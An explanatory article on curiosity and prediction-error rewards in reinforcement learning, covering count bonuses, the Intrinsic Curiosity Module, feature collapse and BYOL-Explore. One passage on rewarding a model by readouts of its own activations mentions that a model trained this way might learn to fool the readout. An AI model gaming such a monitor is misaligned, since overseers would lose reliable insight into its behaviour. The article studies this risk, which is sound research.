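# Curiosity and prediction-error rewards computed from an agent's own learned world model

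## How an agent can compute its own reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Usually a designer supplies the reward, such as the score in a video game. An agent can also compute a reward from its own records and predictions. For example, it can give itself a bonus for reaching a place it has rarely visited or for seeing something it failed to predict. Researchers call this an intrinsic reward, or artificial curiosity. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods, which date from around 1991. Since then, researchers have mainly used them to make agents explore.

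### The reinforcement learning loop

At each time step the agent receives an observation (the pixels on a screen, or the joint angles of a robot), chooses an action, and gets back a new observation and a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define for an open-ended task as the discounted sum of future rewards:

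G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 300 steps away about 5% as much.

An agent has to collect its own data by acting, which Amin and colleagues single out as the difference from other kinds of machine learning. If it visits only a small part of its environment, it learns only about that part. The simplest remedy is undirected exploration, in which the agent takes some actions at random. In directed exploration, the agent uses the data it has recorded to decide where to look next.

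### Why sparse rewards defeat random exploration

Random actions work well enough when rewards are common but fail badly when rewards are rare. The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game whose first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the player must get down a ladder, down a rope and down a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) writes the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing these five stages. If each stage succeeded one time in 14, the product would be about one in 540,000. This is close to the paper's reported rate for uniformly random play, which earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

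The number of attempts an agent needs to find a reward by acting randomly grows exponentially with the length of the action sequence that leads to it. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem, the blind cliff walk, where the agent must pick the right one of two actions at every step and any mistake sends it back to the start. If the reward is N steps away, an agent acting randomly needs on the order of 2^N attempts, or about a thousand for N = 10, a million for N = 20, and a trillion for N = 40.

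DQN, the DeepMind system that learned to play many Atari games from pixels, explored by sometimes taking a random action instead of the one it had chosen. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames.

Researchers have since got much further with this game, partly by using methods other than intrinsic rewards. Salimans and Chen trained an agent to score 74,500 points by letting it practise from successively earlier moments in one recorded demonstration, starting near the end. The method in *Go-Explore* (2019) finished the first level of a version of the game with no randomness after an average of 640 million frames, counting only the runs that finished it. Using intrinsic rewards changes only the reward and requires neither a demonstration nor special access to the game's internals.

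### The simplest case: a bonus for rare states

The usual recipe adds the two kinds of reward together:

r = e + βi

Here e is the extrinsic reward from the environment or the designer, i is the intrinsic reward, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes a weighted sum like this as the main way of combining the two rewards. Without e, the agent is driven by curiosity alone.

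Whether a reward is intrinsic depends on the information used to compute it. Belikov requires that the agent compute an intrinsic reward only from what it observes during its own lifetime, without hidden facts about the environment. Aubret and colleagues adopt a definition of extrinsic reward as a static function that ignores the agent's past experience. An extrinsic reward can arise inside or outside the agent, so they class hunger as extrinsic even though an animal feels it internally.

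The count bonus is the easiest intrinsic reward to understand. The agent keeps a table of how often it has visited each state, and for the nth visit to a state it receives

i = 1/√n

If the nth visit to a state earns a bonus of 1/√n, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5, and the hundredth earns 0.1. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that the confidence interval around an agent's estimates shrinks at the same rate, so the bonus tracks how much the agent still has to find out. A bonus of 1/n would fall to 0.01 by the hundredth visit. They cite a proof that no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent explores too little.

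Counting fails on images because an agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a density model, which learns from past screens to assign a probability to any screen. A new screen that resembles many old ones gets a high probability. Their method then trains the model once on the new screen and calculates how many earlier visits would explain the resulting rise in the screen's probability. This number, called the pseudo-count, replaces n.

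In a test on the game Freeway, pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the true number of visits, but they ranked common and rare events correctly, and an exploration bonus depends mostly on that ranking. On Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents had average scores close to zero, an agent with a pseudo-count bonus learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames.

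### Two learners in one loop

Even the count bonus involves two learners. One is the policy. The other is whatever computes the intrinsic reward, which in this case is just a table. They take turns:

1. The policy acts, and the agent records what happened.
2. The reward model scores those records.
3. The policy shifts towards the actions that scored well.
4. The reward model learns from the same records, which usually lowers the score it will give them next time.

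Suppose an agent has visited room A 100 times and room B once. Another visit to A gives a reward of about 0.1 and another visit to B about 0.7, so the policy learns to go to B. After a hundred more visits to B, another visit there also gives about 0.1, and the policy no longer has a reason to prefer it. The formula is the same, but the policy's own behaviour has reduced the reward for visiting B by a factor of seven. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the extrinsic reward function as stationary and the intrinsic one as non-stationary.

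Most of the methods use a world model, which is richer than a table. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) describes a world model as an agent's internal representation of how its environment behaves, which the agent uses to predict and decide. The forward model is the part that predicts what comes next from the current observation and the action. Raw pixels are hard to predict, so many agents first use a feature network to turn each observation into a shorter list of numbers, then predict those numbers and compare the predictions with the actual values. If the feature network is still learning, the scale on which the agent measures its errors also changes.

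In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of intrinsic reward affects the world model an agent learns. They put 24 intrinsic rewards, one at a time, into the same agent, built on a world-model system called DreamerV3. They also blocked the direct path by which a reward module's training could alter the world model, so a reward could shape the model only through the experience the agent collected.

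The resulting world models differed greatly. The researchers trained a task controller inside each one, before any practice aimed at the task, and compared it with an agent trained on the task in the ordinary way. On simulated bodies with joint sensors, many of the rewards produced controllers that matched the ordinary agent. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting that the agent sees as images, the best controller reached 51% of the ordinary agent's score, and many of the others did no better than random exploration. Rewards based on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress did best overall. These results show that the reward affects the world model through the data the agent collects. The model also affects the reward by design, because each reward module scores states of that same changing model.

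### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

An agent can fail to predict something for two reasons. It may not have seen enough, as with a room it has never entered, which leaves it with reducible, or epistemic, uncertainty. The outcome may also be random, like the flip of a fair coin, in which case the uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric. The standard formula splits an agent's total uncertainty about an outcome into the aleatoric part, which would remain even if the agent knew how the world works, and the epistemic part, which that knowledge would remove.

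Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model that lacks the information or capacity it needs, and training that fails to find the best fit. An agent can't tell from the error alone which cause produced it, and only too little data is a good reason to explore.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on how the data are gathered. The usual description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes is therefore wrong as it stands. In Young's example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1, and measurements can be taken in two places. In the first place, every measurement is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit. In the second, the measurement is the bit. A learner that only gets data from the first place stays exactly one bit uncertain about the second,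 however much data it collects. A single measurement in the second place removes all of that uncertainty.

The example concerns prediction from data that someone else has sampled, but it also applies directly to agents. An agent gathers data by following its policy, and its reward determines where that policy takes it. Whether the agent ever fills a gap in its knowledge therefore depends on the reward.

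### Four families of intrinsic reward

Most intrinsic rewards fall into four families, according to what they measure.

| Family | The agent earns reward for | Simple form |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | outcomes that its model predicted badly | distance between predicted and actual features |
| Novelty | states unlike those it has already seen | 1/√n |
| Learning | improvement in its model | old prediction error minus new prediction error |
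| Influence | states where its actions make a predictable difference | information that actions carry about the next state |

These rewards differ widely for an agent that has watched 10,000 flips of a fair coin. The agent still guesses the next flip no better than chance, so it keeps receiving a surprise reward. This is the root of the noisy-TV problem, in which such agents are drawn to sources of randomness. Heads and tails have each come up about 5,000 times, so a count bonus is about 0.014. A learning reward is close to zero because the agent's predictions have stopped improving. An influence reward is zero because no action changes which side lands up.

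Mantiuk and colleagues put a simple agent into a small grid world with ordinary floor, ice on which it slipped at random, and lava that killed it. Over 10,000 steps, a learning reward (information gain) made the agent explore most thoroughly, but it died often because it kept trying to learn the ice's random behaviour and slid into the lava. An influence reward (empowerment) kept the agent alive, but it stayed where it started and discovered nothing. The sum of the two rewards gave a better ratio of discoveries to deaths than either alone. The experiment was small, with five runs per reward, and the advantage of the combination was smaller when the agent had to learn its own representation of the grid from pixels.

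Other authors divide the field differently. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview, uses two groups, knowledge-based and competence-based, while Aubret and colleagues use three: surprise, novelty and skill learning. The categories aren't sharply separated in any scheme. For example, Bellemare and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the information gained from a state is at most one over its pseudo-count, which links a reward for learning to a reward for novelty.

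### When the reward comes from a changing model

In all four families, the agent's reward comes from a model that its own behaviour trains, so the model changes as the policy learns. The reward may fade before the policy has made use of it, or continue to reinforce something worthless. The policy might even learn to collect data that keep the reward high, whether or not the model improves.

A proposal in AI safety raises the same question. An AI with a good world model will presumably have some internal pattern of activity that represents "human flourishing" or "being honest with the user". The proposal is to find that pattern and reward the AI according to how strongly its plans activate it. This requires a concept readout, a function that takes a network's internal activations and estimates how strongly a concept is present. But the network keeps learning, so the pattern that represented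 honesty last month may represent something slightly different now.

A version of this already works for language models. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained small readouts on the activations of the model Gemma-3-12B-IT to judge whether it had properly withdrawn or corrected a false claim, and used their output as the reward. The complete system, which also flags doubtful claims and has the model revise them as it writes, cut false claims by 58%; the trained model alone accounted for 10 points of the drop. During training they ran the readouts on a frozen copy of the original model, partly because a model trained against a readout of its own activations might learn to fool it. This worked over 360 training steps, though they say heavier optimisation might still defeat it. A frozen copy also lacks anything the model learns later, which would matter more for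 an agent that keeps learning about the world for years.

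## Rewarding errors in predicting the next observation

The oldest form of artificial curiosity rewards an agent when its predictions are wrong. Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, applied it to two neural networks, a controller that chooses actions and a model that predicts the next input from earlier inputs and actions. The controller receives extra reward whenever the prediction differs from the actual input.

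One motive was that when both networks learn at once, the controller may end up repeating one action. The model is trained only on what the controller does, so it never learns where the other actions lead, and the controller never learns to try them. Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* calls this a deadlock and suggests two remedies, adding randomness to the controller's actions and, as a more sophisticated way to improve the model, adding curiosity.

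Like a count bonus, this reward is supposed to shrink as the model learns a situation, so that the controller moves on. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes the controller as getting bored.

The scheme assumes that the model will improve wherever its error is high, which Schmidhuber later called optimistic in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (2005). The assumption fails for coin flips and for events too complex for the model. Also in 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding improvement instead of error. But in 2017 the researchers who brought curiosity to video games still knew of no computationally feasible way to measure improvement, so they went back to rewarding error and changed what the agent had to predict.

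### Why pixel errors mislead

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with predicting pixels through the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can't predict where each leaf will be, so its pixel error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect it.

Pixel error also gives more weight to whatever covers more of the screen. If uniformly random noise fills 40% of a 42-by-42-pixel greyscale image, the size Pathak and colleagues used, and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the best guess for each noisy pixel is 0.5. This leaves an average squared error of 1/12 per noisy pixel. Summed over roughly 706 noisy pixels, the error is about 59 at every step, and training can't reduce it. An unexpected 5-by-5-pixel object adds at most 25, and only until the model learns to expect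 it.

Pathak and colleagues wanted features that represent what the agent controls and anything else that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The features should ignore things that the agent doesn't control and that don't affect it, such as leaves.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module, or ICM, learns such features with three networks. Suppose the agent was in state s, took action a and arrived in state s′. (A state here is the latest four frames of the game.)

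1. The feature network φ turns each state into a vector of 288 numbers, φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. The inverse model receives both vectors and guesses which action the agent took. Its loss is low when it gives the actual action a high probability: L_I = −log p(a | φ(s), φ(s′)).
3. The forward model f receives φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′). Its loss is half the squared distance between the prediction and the actual vector: L_F = ½‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖².
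4. The intrinsic reward is the same squared distance with a scaling factor η: i = (η/2)‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖².

In pseudocode:

```
repeat:
    a     = sample an action from policy(s)
    s2, e = environment(a)            # e: extrinsic reward, usually 0
    L_I   = -log inverse(phi(s), phi(s2))[a]
    L_F   = 0.5 * ||forward(phi(s), a) - phi(s2)||^2
    r     = e + eta * L_F
    update phi, inverse and forward to lower 0.8*L_I + 0.2*L_F
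    update policy to raise the expected sum of r
    s     = s2
```

The reward is the forward loss multiplied by η. Training the forward model therefore lowers the reward, while the policy learns to raise it by going where the forward model predicts poorly.

### What the inverse model is for

Without the inverse model, training could reach a useless solution. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) explain in *Sensorimotor World Models* that if the feature network outputs the same vector for every image, the forward model can predict that vector perfectly. In a curious agent, the reward would then be zero everywhere. The inverse loss penalises this collapse. With four equally likely actions and constant features, the inverse model's lowest possible loss is log 4, or about 1.39, which it reaches by giving each action a probability of 1/4. The loss can fall below that only if the features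 carry information about the action.

The inverse model also makes the features selective. The movement of leaves doesn't help it infer which button the agent pressed, so representing the leaves doesn't reduce its loss. If the features omit the leaves, the forward model doesn't have to predict their movement, and the leaves add nothing to the reward.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested this selectivity with images of two dots, one that moved according to the action and one that moved at random. They trained a feature network on the forward and inverse losses together. Although the network had 64 output dimensions, its features varied significantly along only two, which matched the position of the controlled dot, and they did not encode the other dot. The data came from a fixed collection, so the experiment tested the features but not exploration. The researchers also warn that a biased policy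 can make an irrelevant part of the scene correlate with the agent's actions, and the feature network may then encode that part. A curious agent's policy keeps changing, so these correlations may change too.

### What inverse-dynamics features leave out

An oncoming car doesn't indicate which way the agent has just steered, so the inverse loss does little to train the feature network to represent the car, even though Pathak and colleagues wanted it represented. Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

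*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proves that features can be ideal for predicting actions but inadequate for choosing good ones. The researchers also showed the problem in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained a feature network with an inverse model on 50,000 transitions from random play, froze it, and trained an agent on its output. The agent can't move the fruit, and a decoder could recover the fruit's position from the features only with a large error. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car whose features omit the colour of a traffic light. The agent learned more slowly and ended with lower returns than an agent using features trained to predict the future.

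The features can also merge places that the agent needs to tell apart. Suppose the agent can step left or right along a long corridor of numbered squares, and the features record only the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3. A step right raises the remainder by one (or takes it from 2 back to 0) and a step left does the reverse, so the inverse model identifies every action correctly and the forward model predicts every next remainder correctly. The agent could then walk into a part of the corridor it had never visited and receive no curiosity reward.

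A one-step inverse loss allows such an odd code, though a real network needn't learn it. The network that Ivashkov and colleagues trained on a single dot learned a faithful map of the dot's positions. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) uses observations several steps apart. In the corridor, three steps right and three steps left lead to the same remainder, so the features must contain more than the remainder to show which way the agent set off. In a test on 14,000 pictures of a robot arm, the features captured the arm's position and left out distractions such as a playing television and colour-changing lights.

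### Squared error as surprisal

In information theory, an event's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability the observer gave it beforehand. An event the observer was certain would happen has a surprisal of 0, and one given a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of 6.9. Burda and colleagues define the curiosity reward as the surprisal of the next features, with squared error as a special case.

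Suppose the forward model's output f marks the centre of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over the next features, with the same fixed variance σ² in each of d dimensions. Then

−log p(φ(s′) | s, a) = ‖φ(s′) − f‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2) log(2πσ²)

The last term is the same for every transition, so it does not affect which transitions count as more surprising. The rest is the ICM reward with η = 1/σ².

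A model with a fixed variance can't represent how uncertain its predictions are. If a feature varies at random with variance v, the agent still receives an expected reward of v/(2σ²) when the model predicts the correct average, and this reward doubles when v doubles. If the model learned the variance as well, its expected surprisal would be ½ log(2πev), which grows only logarithmically with v. Learning the variance therefore weakens the agent's attraction to randomness but doesn't remove it.

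### Finding a goal in VizDoom

Pathak and colleagues first tested ICM in VizDoom, a research platform based on the shooter game Doom. The agent sees a maze of nine rooms in first person and can move forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. It gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest and nothing otherwise, and an episode ends after 2,100 steps at the latest. They made the task harder by moving the starting point:

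- In the "dense" setting, the agent starts at one of 17 places across the map, some of them near the vest.
- In the "sparse" setting, it always starts about 270 steps away by the best route.
- In the "very sparse" setting, it starts about 350 steps away.

All the main agents learned with A3C, a standard algorithm from 2016. One had no curiosity and explored by occasionally taking random actions. Another, ICM-pixels, had no inverse model and received its curiosity reward for errors in predicting the next image. Each method had three runs.

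The agent without curiosity learned the dense task slowly and failed the sparse and very sparse ones. ICM-pixels did about as well as ICM in the sparse setting but never succeeded in the very sparse one. ICM reached a perfect score there in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three. In another test in the sparse setting, the researchers replaced 40% of the image with white noise. ICM still got a perfect score, while ICM-pixels did much worse than without the noise. The agent had no control over this noise, so the test doesn't cover randomness that an agent can trigger.

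Pathak and colleagues also compared ICM's 100% score in the sparse setting with published results for VIME, a method that rewards information gain, which had a mean score of 46.1% and a median of 27.1%. This comparison is weaker because VIME used TRPO rather than A3C, and TRPO alone averaged 26.0% while A3C alone scored zero. A more useful control replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers. None of those agents found the vest, so the benefit didn't come just from adding a varying reward.

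### Playing Super Mario Bros. without a score

With no extrinsic reward, the VizDoom agent learned to follow corridors and sometimes crossed the whole map. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained only on the curiosity reward completed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest it may have learned this because dying early limits the agent to scenes it can already predict. A pit at 38% of the level helped stop it, because jumping across takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

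A simpler explanation is that the agent avoided death because dying ended all later reward. A squared error is never negative, so the agent gains by staying alive, regardless of what it finds interesting. Burda and colleagues removed this incentive by treating death as an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. Their agents still avoided dying, because the start was familiar and gave little reward, which supports the curiosity explanation.

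Pathak and colleagues then took the policy that had learned on Level 1 and measured how far it got on later levels. They ran it unchanged, trained it further on the new level with curiosity alone, and compared it with agents that started from scratch. These are the average distances:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 policy, unchanged | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1 policy, 1.5 million more iterations | 466 | 97.5 |
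| From scratch, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| From scratch, longer training | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

Level 3 is a daytime scene like Level 1, and the unchanged policy did far better there than any agent trained from scratch. Level 2 takes place at night, and the policy needed further training before it was useful there. Its final lead over the agent trained for 3.5 million iterations is too small to mean much, since both averages have standard errors above 30.

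On Level 3, further training made the policy much worse. The agent reached a point it couldn't get past, and it could already predict everything before that point, so its reward fell almost to zero. As it kept updating its policy with so little reward, it gradually lost the skills it had learned on Level 1.

The VizDoom agent transferred better. After training on one map with curiosity as its only reward, it learned the task with very sparse rewards on a new map with different textures. It learned faster than an ICM agent trained from scratch and reached a higher score. ICM-pixels failed to transfer.

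These results date from 2017, and part of the limit on Mario came from the training method. A year later, Burda and colleagues used a newer algorithm, PPO, with far longer training and 2,048 parallel copies of the game. Their purely curious agent discovered 11 levels, although it used a frozen random feature network instead of inverse-dynamics features. They also suggest caution, because designers build games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. In a few Atari games where score has little to do with novelty, a curious agent could score below a random one.

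### What later methods kept

Some later agents kept ICM's features but used a different reward. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) argued that forward models take a lot of computation and are prone to error, and that exploration bonuses fade while the agent still has reason to return to a place. They kept the inverse model to train the features, but rewarded the agent for reaching states whose features differed from those stored earlier in the same episode. This memory is cleared between episodes, so the agent can be rewarded again for visiting a familiar place. The reward is scaled by a second measure of novelty, which changes more slowly and covers the whole of training. Their agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall!, an Atari game where no earlier algorithm had scored above zero without demonstrations or hand-made features.

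Ivashkov and colleagues use the inverse model to train a world model for planning, without a curiosity reward. In a simulated task where a robot arm moves a cube, their planner succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 59% with a leading alternative method of preventing collapse.

The complete module is also still in use. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines it with PPO and rewards only errors above the current batch's average. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) applies the module to a mathematical search problem. The method in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) learns how much error to expect in each situation and rewards the agent for departures from that baseline rather than for raw error.

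## Frozen and learned features inside the reward

The reward that ICM gives for the same transition can change for two reasons. The forward model learns, so its prediction gets closer to the target, and the feature network learns, so the target itself moves. Curiosity needs the first change because the reward has to fall as the agent gets to know a place. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues recommend keeping the second change as small as possible, since agents learn poorly from a reward that keeps changing.

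Suppose the forward model's prediction is a distance of 3 from the actual features, so the squared error is 9. Further training doubles the length of every feature vector, and the forward model adjusts to match. The distance is now 6 and the squared error is 36, so the agent gets four times the reward for the same transition, even though the prediction is no worse relative to the length of the feature vectors.

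### Compact, sufficient and stable

Burda and colleagues look for features that are compact, sufficient and stable. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail, which makes them easier to predict. Sufficient features contain everything important, which matters because the agent gets no reward for exploring something its features omit. Stable features stay the same for the same observation throughout training.

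They compared four options:

- With pixels, there is no feature network and the forward model predicts the image itself.
- Random features are the output of a network that keeps its random starting weights.
- A variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short vector and to rebuild the image from it. The vector serves as the features.
- Inverse-dynamics features come from a network that learns to identify the agent's action, as in ICM.

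| | Pixels | Random | Autoencoder | Inverse dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Sufficient | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |
| Stable | Yes | Yes | No | No |

No option clearly meets all three criteria. Pixels lose no information, but a single frame in this study had 7,056 of them, compared with the 512 numbers that the feature networks output. An autoencoder may keep noise because rebuilding the image requires it. A random network may or may not preserve what matters.

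One compromise is to train a feature network first and then freeze it, but suitable training images are hard to collect. An agent that acts at random mostly sees what lies near its starting point, so the features would suit the opening of the game and little else. The agent would already have to explore well to collect better images.

### Curiosity alone in 54 environments

The study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two 3D mazes. The main experiments gave the agents no extrinsic reward. Burda and colleagues also hid the end of each episode from the agents, which removed the incentive to stay alive that games such as Mario otherwise provide. In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play to knock out bricks, an agent can reach a high score when its only reward is +1 for every step it stays alive.

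The researchers first tried pixels, autoencoder features, random features and inverse-dynamics features on eight Atari games and Mario. Pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features were somewhat unstable and did no better than random or inverse-dynamics features, so the researchers tested only random and inverse-dynamics features on the full set of Atari games. They used the game score to judge the agents but never gave the agents access to it.

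The curious agent outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. For most of training, the figures were 71% and 67%. The agent did better with inverse-dynamics features than with random ones in 55% of games, about 26 wins to 22, which could easily be due to chance.

So learning the features helped the agents little here. Burda and colleagues think random features did well partly because a frozen target is easier for the forward model to learn, and partly because Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve the important information.

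In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that the score in such games has little to do with exploring, or that the agent explored badly. In a few cases the agent seemed to be minimising its score. Curiosity can also favour behaviour that doesn't raise the score. In Pong, the games got longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising the number of bounces instead of winning points. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the Atari emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

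Learned features had a clearer advantage on new levels of Mario. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level using only curiosity, then continued the training on another level. The early training helped agents with either kind of features on a level with the same daytime colours, but it helped only the agent with inverse-dynamics features on a level with night-time colours. One plausible reason is that training a network to identify actions favours features that respond to shapes and movement, while a random network is as likely to respond to colour as to anything else. The test covered only two new levels, and the researchers say it needs repeating on many more.

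Radji and Maillard (2026) defend frozen features in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, arguing that learning features makes exploration depend on fragile settings such as the learning rate. In their method, each feature is the cosine of a random weighted sum of the observation's values, and an exact formula computes the bonus from the features of all the states visited so far. The bonus requires no neural network training, and it competed well with established methods on control and navigation tasks.

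### How features collapse

If the feature network were trained on the forward error alone, nothing would stop its features from collapsing to a constant. This would be the simplest way to learn features, and it is the same as ICM without its inverse model.

Shrinking the features has the opposite effect to doubling them. If every feature vector shrinks to a tenth of its length and the forward model adjusts, a squared error of 9 becomes 0.09. Training adjusts the networks to reduce this error, and shrinking the features always reduces it, regardless of what the agent has learned. Le Tolguenec, Rachelson and colleagues (2022) warn in *Curiosity creates Diversity in Policy Search* that, taken to its limit, this shrinking leaves the feature network mapping every state to zero.

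Judged by the reward alone, a collapsed feature network looks the same as a fully explored world.

Collapse can also be partial. The squared error is a sum over features, so the network reduces it most by dropping the features that are hardest to predict. Some of these are noise, but others describe things the agent hasn't learned yet, which curiosity should lead it to.

The policy is trained to increase the prediction error and the other networks are trained to reduce it, a setup that Le Tolguenec and colleagues call adversarial. The forward model can reduce the error only by predicting better, but the feature network can also reduce it by discarding information.

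### A separate task for the feature network

One remedy is to give the feature network a second task that it can't do with constant features, such as predicting the action, as in ICM's inverse model, or reconstructing the image, as in an autoencoder. A third option is a contrastive loss, which pushes the features of different states apart. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (2022) does this with a penalty of exp(−C × distance), where distance is measured between the feature vectors of two states. The penalty is 1 when the vectors are identical and about 0.05 when C × distance is 3.

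The drawback is that the second task determines what the features contain, including any gaps or noise. The designer also has to balance the losses, and a balance that works in one environment may not work in another. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* had to add a second contrastive penalty when it moved to a nearly unlimited supply of random mazes, because one was no longer enough to stop the features of what the agent controls from collapsing. The reward also keeps shifting because the features are still being learned.

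Freezing the feature network rules out both collapse and drift, but anything the random network fails to capture stays missing for good.

### Slowly updated target networks

A third remedy lets the target features learn, but with a delay. It comes from image recognition, where Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, trained one network (the online network) to predict the features that a second network (the target network) computes from a differently distorted version of the same image. Training adjusts only the online network, with weights θ. After each step, the target network's weights ξ move slightly towards it:

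ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.99, the target's starting weights still make up 37% of the average after 100 steps but less than 1% after 500.

To measure the quality of the features, Grill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them to recognise photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. They tried several speeds for the target:

| Target network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen at its random starting weights (τ = 1) | 18.8% |
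| Slow average, τ = 0.999 | 69.8% |
| Slow average, τ = 0.99 | 72.5% |
| Slow average, τ = 0.9 | 68.4% |
| Copied from the online network at every step (τ = 0) | 0.3% |

The random network's features gave only 1.4% accuracy, but a network trained to predict them reached 18.8%, so a network can learn something about images even from an arbitrary target. Because the target is a slow average of the online network, it improves as the online network does, which gives the online network something better to predict.

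When the target copied the online network at every step, the features collapsed. Grill and colleagues suspected that the slow average mainly gives the predictor, the last part of the online network, time to keep up with its target. When they removed the slow average and made the predictor learn faster instead, accuracy was still 66.5%.

Tang, Guo and colleagues proved a version of this in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) for a simplified agent with linear features and a fixed policy. They assume that the predictor is always the best possible one for the current features, and that training changes the features only through the predictor's input, treating the target as fixed. The feature vectors can then rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them stay constant, so they can't shrink to zero or merge. In 100 randomly generated environments,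 the features began to collapse when the researchers dropped either condition. The first condition is hard to meet with a curious agent, because it seeks out places where its predictor is still poor.

### One loss for features and reward

Guo, Thakoor and colleagues (2022), in *BYOL-Explore*, used a slow target to build a curious agent with no inverse model or other extra task. A single prediction loss trains the features and the forward model and also supplies the reward:

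1. The online network summarises what the agent has seen and done so far.
2. From this summary and the actions that follow, it predicts the features of the next several observations (up to 8 in Atari).
3. The target network, with τ = 0.99, computes the actual features of those observations.
4. The loss for each prediction is the squared distance between the predicted and actual vectors, after scaling both to length 1.
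5. The reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the losses of all the predictions made about it.

Scaling the vectors to length 1 keeps them from shrinking, but they could still all point the same way, so the method also needs the slow target.

Guo and colleagues tested the agent on ten Atari games that are hard to explore and on DM-HARD-8, eight 3D tasks in which the agent must handle objects in the right order to reach a reward. The scores below are averages on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100, with each game's score capped at 100. All the agents also received the extrinsic reward.

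| Agent | Ten Atari games | DM-HARD-8 |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL-Explore | 93.6 | 69.9 |
| BYOL-Explore with a frozen random target | 6.8 | 19.9 |
| Random network distillation | 78.3 | 14.4 |
| ICM | 57.4 | 12.4 |
| No curiosity | 63.4 | 7.1 |

Freezing the target cut the score from 93.6 to 6.8, far below the 63.4 scored by the agent with no curiosity reward. This is probably because the policy shared its image-processing layers with the online network. With a frozen target, those layers had to learn to predict random features, which may have made the policy worse at everything. Random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting a frozen random network, scored 78.3 on the same games. The Atari result is therefore better evidence about what to train a policy's features on than about whether to use frozen features in a reward.

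The 3D tasks are more informative about the reward. In Navigate Cubes, which mostly requires moving around, the agent with a frozen target, random network distillation and the full method all got the maximum score. In Throw Across, both agents with frozen targets scored 0, while the full method scored 8.5 and a human scored 5.7. Guo and colleagues argue that predicting random features leads an agent to explore space but not to interact with objects or use tools.

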